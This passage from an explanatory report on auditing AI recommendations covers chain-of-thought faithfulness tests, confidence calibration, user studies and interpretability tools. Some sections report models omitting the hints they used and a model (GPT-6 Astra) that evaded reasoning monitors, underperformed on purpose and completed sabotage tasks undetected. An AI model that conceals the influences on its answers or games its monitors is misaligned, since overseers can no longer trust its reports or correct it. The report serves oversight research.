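faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran this test in 2025. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the switched cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a reviewer can't assume that a long explanation is complete. Models rewarded in training for using hints mentioned using them less than 2% of the time.

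These models are old now. Even then, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than ordinary language models did.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions, and assessed the reasoning with two automatic methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 classified whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. The other searched for keywords such as "professor", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and passed unclear cases to three other language models.

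| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the word search and three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data tags give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
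| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor. The reasoning nearly always mentioned him, but Claude concluded that the answer depended on him in only about half of the cases. A model can write "the professor says C, but let me work it out", then produce an argument that also ends at C. If the insurer's model did this with the supervisor's remark, the medical director would at least know that the remark was there.

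Rates also differed widely between models, from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, as judged by Claude. Model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's test. Young thinks more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model contributed to the increase. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that faithfulness also varies with where and how a cue about someone's preference reaches the model. An insurer therefore can't use the rate from one test to predict how often its own model will leave out a supervisor's opinion.

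Models may also have failed to mention the hint in some cases because it didn't cause the switch. The hint about an earlier conversation changed only 11% of answers, and models sometimes change an answer for no particular reason. If 3% of all answers would have moved to the hinted option by chance, the hint didn't cause about 180 of the 650 switches. Leaving those out would raise the acknowledgment rate from 35.5% to about 49%. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance, and by keeping only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

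A model's use of a hint may be harder to detect when the hint points to the right answer. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A reviewer might then think the model had worked out an answer it had copied from a hint, and trust it too much on the next case that comes without one.

The accountable person may also never see the reasoning, because many products show only the final answer. Young's rougher keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the instructions told them to select exactly one answer, so many final answers may have contained little else. Either way,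 an insurer that stores only the final answers would lose the more informative text.

The insurer can run a similar test on its own files by deleting the supervisor's remark and rerunning the model several times. If the recommendation regularly changes, the remark mattered, whatever reasons the model gives. Somebody has to suspect the remark before running this test, but the insurer could also routinely remove all opinions from a sample of files and count how many recommendations change.

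### OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra

AI companies also read their models' reasoning to catch misbehaviour, usually with another program's help. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that this has become harder. Astra has more control than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, over what appears in its chain of thought, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being flagged, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

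OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Nobody would normally tell an insurer's model to hide a supervisor's remark, so these results don't show how often Astra's explanations omit an influence in ordinary work. But the better a model can control its reasoning text, the less we can trust that text as a record of the computation. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

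Future models may write out less of their reasoning for people to read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes data through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more computation before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune they were alarmed, mainly because other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all.

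### Three ways to get a confidence score

A language model's confidence percentage can come from token probabilities, from the model's own statement, or from agreement between repeated answers. These methods can give very different numbers for the same recommendation.

Token probabilities are the numbers a model calculates to choose its next word. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) argues that they have a theoretical advantage because they come directly from what the model has learned and don't depend on its ability to report its own uncertainty. But they measure how likely a wording is rather than how likely a decision is. If "end payment" has a probability of 45%, "stop payment" 40% and "continue payment" 15%, the top wording scores only 45%, although 85% of the probability favours ending payment. And if the model has just written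 a paragraph that concludes "so payment should end", it will give a matching answer a high probability even if the paragraph's reasoning is weak. Many commercial systems don't give customers these probabilities.

Anyone can ask a language model how confident it is, but the percentage it gives is generated text, like the rest of its answer. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, training on text teaches a model what people say when they feel sure, but not whether such people usually turn out to be right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small language models state nearly the highest possible confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated confidence did.

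Larger models can also be poorly calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence and graded them by *Brier score*, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than the benchmark's baseline for calibrated random guessing.

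An accurate model can lose to a guesser in this way. Suppose each question has four options. Somebody who guesses at random and always says "25%" gets a Brier score of

0.25 × (1 − 0.25)² + 0.75 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.19

A model that is right 75% of the time but always states 100% confidence scores 0.25 × (0 − 1)² = 0.25, which is worse, although it is right far more often.

The most extreme recent result comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a leading model attempt 100 open conjectures, which are statements nobody has yet proved or disproved. The model estimated its chance of resolving each one at 61.7% on average, but it resolved 10.3%. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, whereas stating 10.3% every time would have scored 0.092. But its estimates were more often than not higher for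 the conjectures it resolved than for the rest, so they were useful for deciding what to try first, though not for predicting how many attempts would succeed.

Unsolved conjectures are an unusually hard test, and Khaitan and colleagues call the results exploratory. But training may contribute to the overconfidence. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to describe their own behaviour correctly, cites evidence that calibration can worsen after reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that developers use for reasoning models.

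To measure agreement, you ask the model the same question several times and count how often the most common answer appears. If eight of ten runs recommend ending payment, the score is 80%. This works with any model, but ten runs take ten times as much computation as one, and the method detects only mistakes that vary from run to run. If the supervisor's remark leads the model to the same mistake in every run, the score will be 100%.

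*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a method that combines agreement among a model's answers with the confidence it states. The method usually took four answers to each question, chose the most common one, and averaged the confidence percentages the model had given with that answer. The expected calibration error was about 18 percentage points on questions like those used for training and 31 points on other kinds. Extra training in calibration reduced these errors to 10 and 18 points.

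The paper also combined stated confidence with token probabilities by averaging over all the digits the model might have written after "0.", weighting each by its probability, instead of using only the digit it wrote. If 8 and 9 each have a probability of 50%, and each digit stands for the middle of its range, the score is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.90. On familiar kinds of questions, these scores ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 84% of the time before the extra training and 88% after it.

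These studies used different models and questions, so their figures don't show which method is best. A buyer can compare all three methods on a few hundred past cases with known outcomes. Given the results on unfamiliar questions, the comparison is probably worth repeating whenever the type of case changes. The screen should also label which kind of percentage it shows.

### Fact-checking with the evidence one click away

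Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested how people use a language model's verdict, certainty and written reasons when they can also read the evidence. They showed 208 people eight claims each, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model had judged each claim true or false from two short documents, which people could open with a click. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

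One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and the third saw only the verdict and the model's certainty.

| Share of verdicts people used | Verdict explained | Certainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Model wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| High certainty | 66% | 58% | 64% |
| Low certainty | 50% | 46% | 44% |

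The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but people were clearly more likely to use verdicts with high certainty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also reports that people in this experiment felt slightly surer of their decisions when the verdicts had high certainty.

The model's certainty carried no information about whether a verdict was right, because Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that the model was right on half of them at both levels of certainty. People should have ignored it, though they couldn't have known this in advance. They still used about twice as many right verdicts as wrong ones, probably mostly because of the evidence. They named the evidence as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen, and 64% of them opened both documents for every claim.

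Written explanations made people less likely to read everything. In the two groups that saw them, 55% and 57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% in the group that didn't. Similarly, planners in the shift-planning experiment who saw explanations spent a smaller share of their time looking at the schedule. Reading less apparently did no harm here, since people with explanations did not use significantly more wrong verdicts. Some said that a mismatch between the explanation and the evidence helped them spot the model's errors.

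The conditions were favourable, because the evidence consisted of two short documents and people lost nothing by choosing more research. A medical director with a 300-page file and a queue of other patients would find it much harder to check an explanation. The evidence could also mislead, because Warren and colleagues had left out where the documents came from, and some people treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source.

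The certainty figure was also easy to misread because, like the score in Cau and Spano's loan task, it was calculated from entropy. For the windmill claim, the screen showed a verdict of false "with 31% certainty". That cannot be the probability the model gave to "false", because the model chose among three labels (true, false and not enough information), and the most likely of three must have a probability of at least 33%. On a scale of this kind, where an even split scores 0 and complete certainty scores 100, probabilities of 72%, 20% and 8% would give 31.

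### Quiz players with two AI teammates

The players in *AI, Take the Wheel* had to choose between two AI systems as well as judge them. Teams drawn from 23 experienced quiz players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw each system's answer, confidence score and short explanation, and gave a final answer.

One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team correctly answered nitrogen. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence after an arithmetic mistake, and the other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. The team would have lost the points if it had followed the higher score.

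Overall, the players' first answers were right 43% of the time, a randomly picked AI answer 59%, and the final answers 82%. This result is much better than those of most experiments described earlier. The players were skilled, cared about winning, and often knew things the AI systems did not.

Confidence scores contributed little. An observer who coded videos of the games found that teams mentioned the scores as a reason for only 2% of their decisions, and about half of those decisions were right. Different people built the 16 AI systems, so a score of 93% from one could not be compared directly with 87% from another. A hospital that buys several AI products could have the same problem.

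Explanations that cited specific clues were associated with a 12% increase in appropriate switching, but other factors may have caused the increase. Nobody assigned the explanations at random, and a system that cites clues may also give better answers or get easier questions.

Players also responded to weaker signs of quality. Quotations and similarity to the question's wording helped predict which explanations players chose, so a system could persuade people by quoting the question back to them. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question, as rated by another language model, were better predictors of whether the answer was right. Of the leading features, only citing evidence predicted both players' choices and correctness.

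Agreement from an AI could mislead players. When a player's first answer was wrong and one of the two AI systems gave the same answer, the player failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. Two systems trained on similar text may make the same mistake, so agreement from a second AI gives a doctor weaker support than agreement from a colleague who examined the patient separately.

The systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the question writers targeted known weaknesses of AI. Newer models might have more useful confidence scores, but this experiment can't show whether they do.

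### Models with a known rule inside

An auditor can also look inside the model for the causes of a recommendation. Testing whether this works requires a model whose real rule is known. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) made 720 such models by training copies of a small language model to follow randomly generated decision trees.

Each case had ten fields. Under one rule, for example, a model should say yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Zhong and colleagues trained a third of the models to give the true rule as their reason and another third to give a false rule that used entirely different fields, such as whether the user is authorised. They did not train the remaining models to give reasons.

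The auditor was itself a pair of language models. It saw ten cases with the model's decisions, worked out a rule, and used it to predict the decisions on 90 other cases. In some versions, it also received the model's written reasons or the output of one tool for looking inside the model:

| What the auditor received besides ten cases | Model not trained to explain | Model gives true reasons | Model gives false reasons |
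|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Written reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Reading a model's stated reasons works at least as well as any tool when the reasons are true, but slightly worse than ignoring them when they are false. In practice, an auditor doesn't know which of the three kinds of model it is dealing with, so a method that works about equally well for all of them is valuable.

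*Relevance patching* was the best such method. It builds on gradients, which measure how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each input. *Circuit tracing*, which is meant to map the route from input to output inside the network, gave no reliable benefit, and neither did several other well-known tools. Zhong and colleagues found that the results from these tools mostly reflected which field was being examined, and hardly reflected whether the model used that field in its decision.

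Relevance patching raised accuracy by only three to six percentage points, and the gain was smaller for complicated rules. For trees with four questions in a row, the auditor was right 61% of the time with it and 57% without it, while guessing would give about 50%. A simple program that did not use the model's internals did almost as well. It generated many decision trees that fitted the ten cases and took a vote among them, which was right 77.1% of the time for the models not trained to explain and 78.5% for those that gave false reasons. But the program's designers knew that the rule was a decision tree, which nobody would know about an insurer's model.

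Zhong and colleagues point out that their models were small, with two billion adjustable numbers, and that their rules were artificial. They argue that tools that fail under these favourable conditions are unlikely to succeed with real models. Their auditor also couldn't choose its cases, whereas an insurer can change one detail in a file and run the model again.

### A language model with named concepts

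Rudin responded to the black box by building a model that people can read. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts that people can understand and trained a program to mark where these occur in the training text. Just before the model produces each word, its calculation passes through a layer where many of the numbers stand for these concepts. The score for each possible word is a sum, so each concept's contribution to it can be calculated exactly.

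For the nursing home patient, the sum in favour of "end" over "continue" might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Part of the calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Able to walk | +0.9 |
| Wound healing | +0.6 |
| Severe pain | −0.4 |
| Part without a name | +0.9 |
| Total | +2.0 |

If these are the only two options, a total of 2.0 corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−2.0)) = 88% for ending payment. Each row is part of the calculation, unlike a written reason. If the supervisor's remark affects the recommendation through a concept such as "opinion of a superior", that concept appears in the table, and an engineer can reduce its influence without retraining the model.

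But the remark might also affect the total through the unnamed part, which exists because even 33,000 concepts cannot cover everything in a text. Without that part, the total would be 1.1 and the probability 75%. The medical director would know the size of this unexplained contribution, which a written explanation does not give, but not what it consists of. Madsen and colleagues report that a larger share of the calculation passes through concepts as they train larger models with more computing power.

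Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues also report that the loss in performance from using concepts stayed small and fixed across a thousandfold range of computing power. These are the developer's own results, and a model with eight billion adjustable numbers is small by current standards. The results suggest that the loss may be acceptable, but an insurer would need to measure it on its own claims.

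The table also doesn't show how the network decided that "severe pain" applies. That step is still a black box, as it was for the bird classifier that recognised features before a tree identified the species. If the contribution came from a note that reads "no severe pain", the medical director could find the mistake only by comparing the table with the file.
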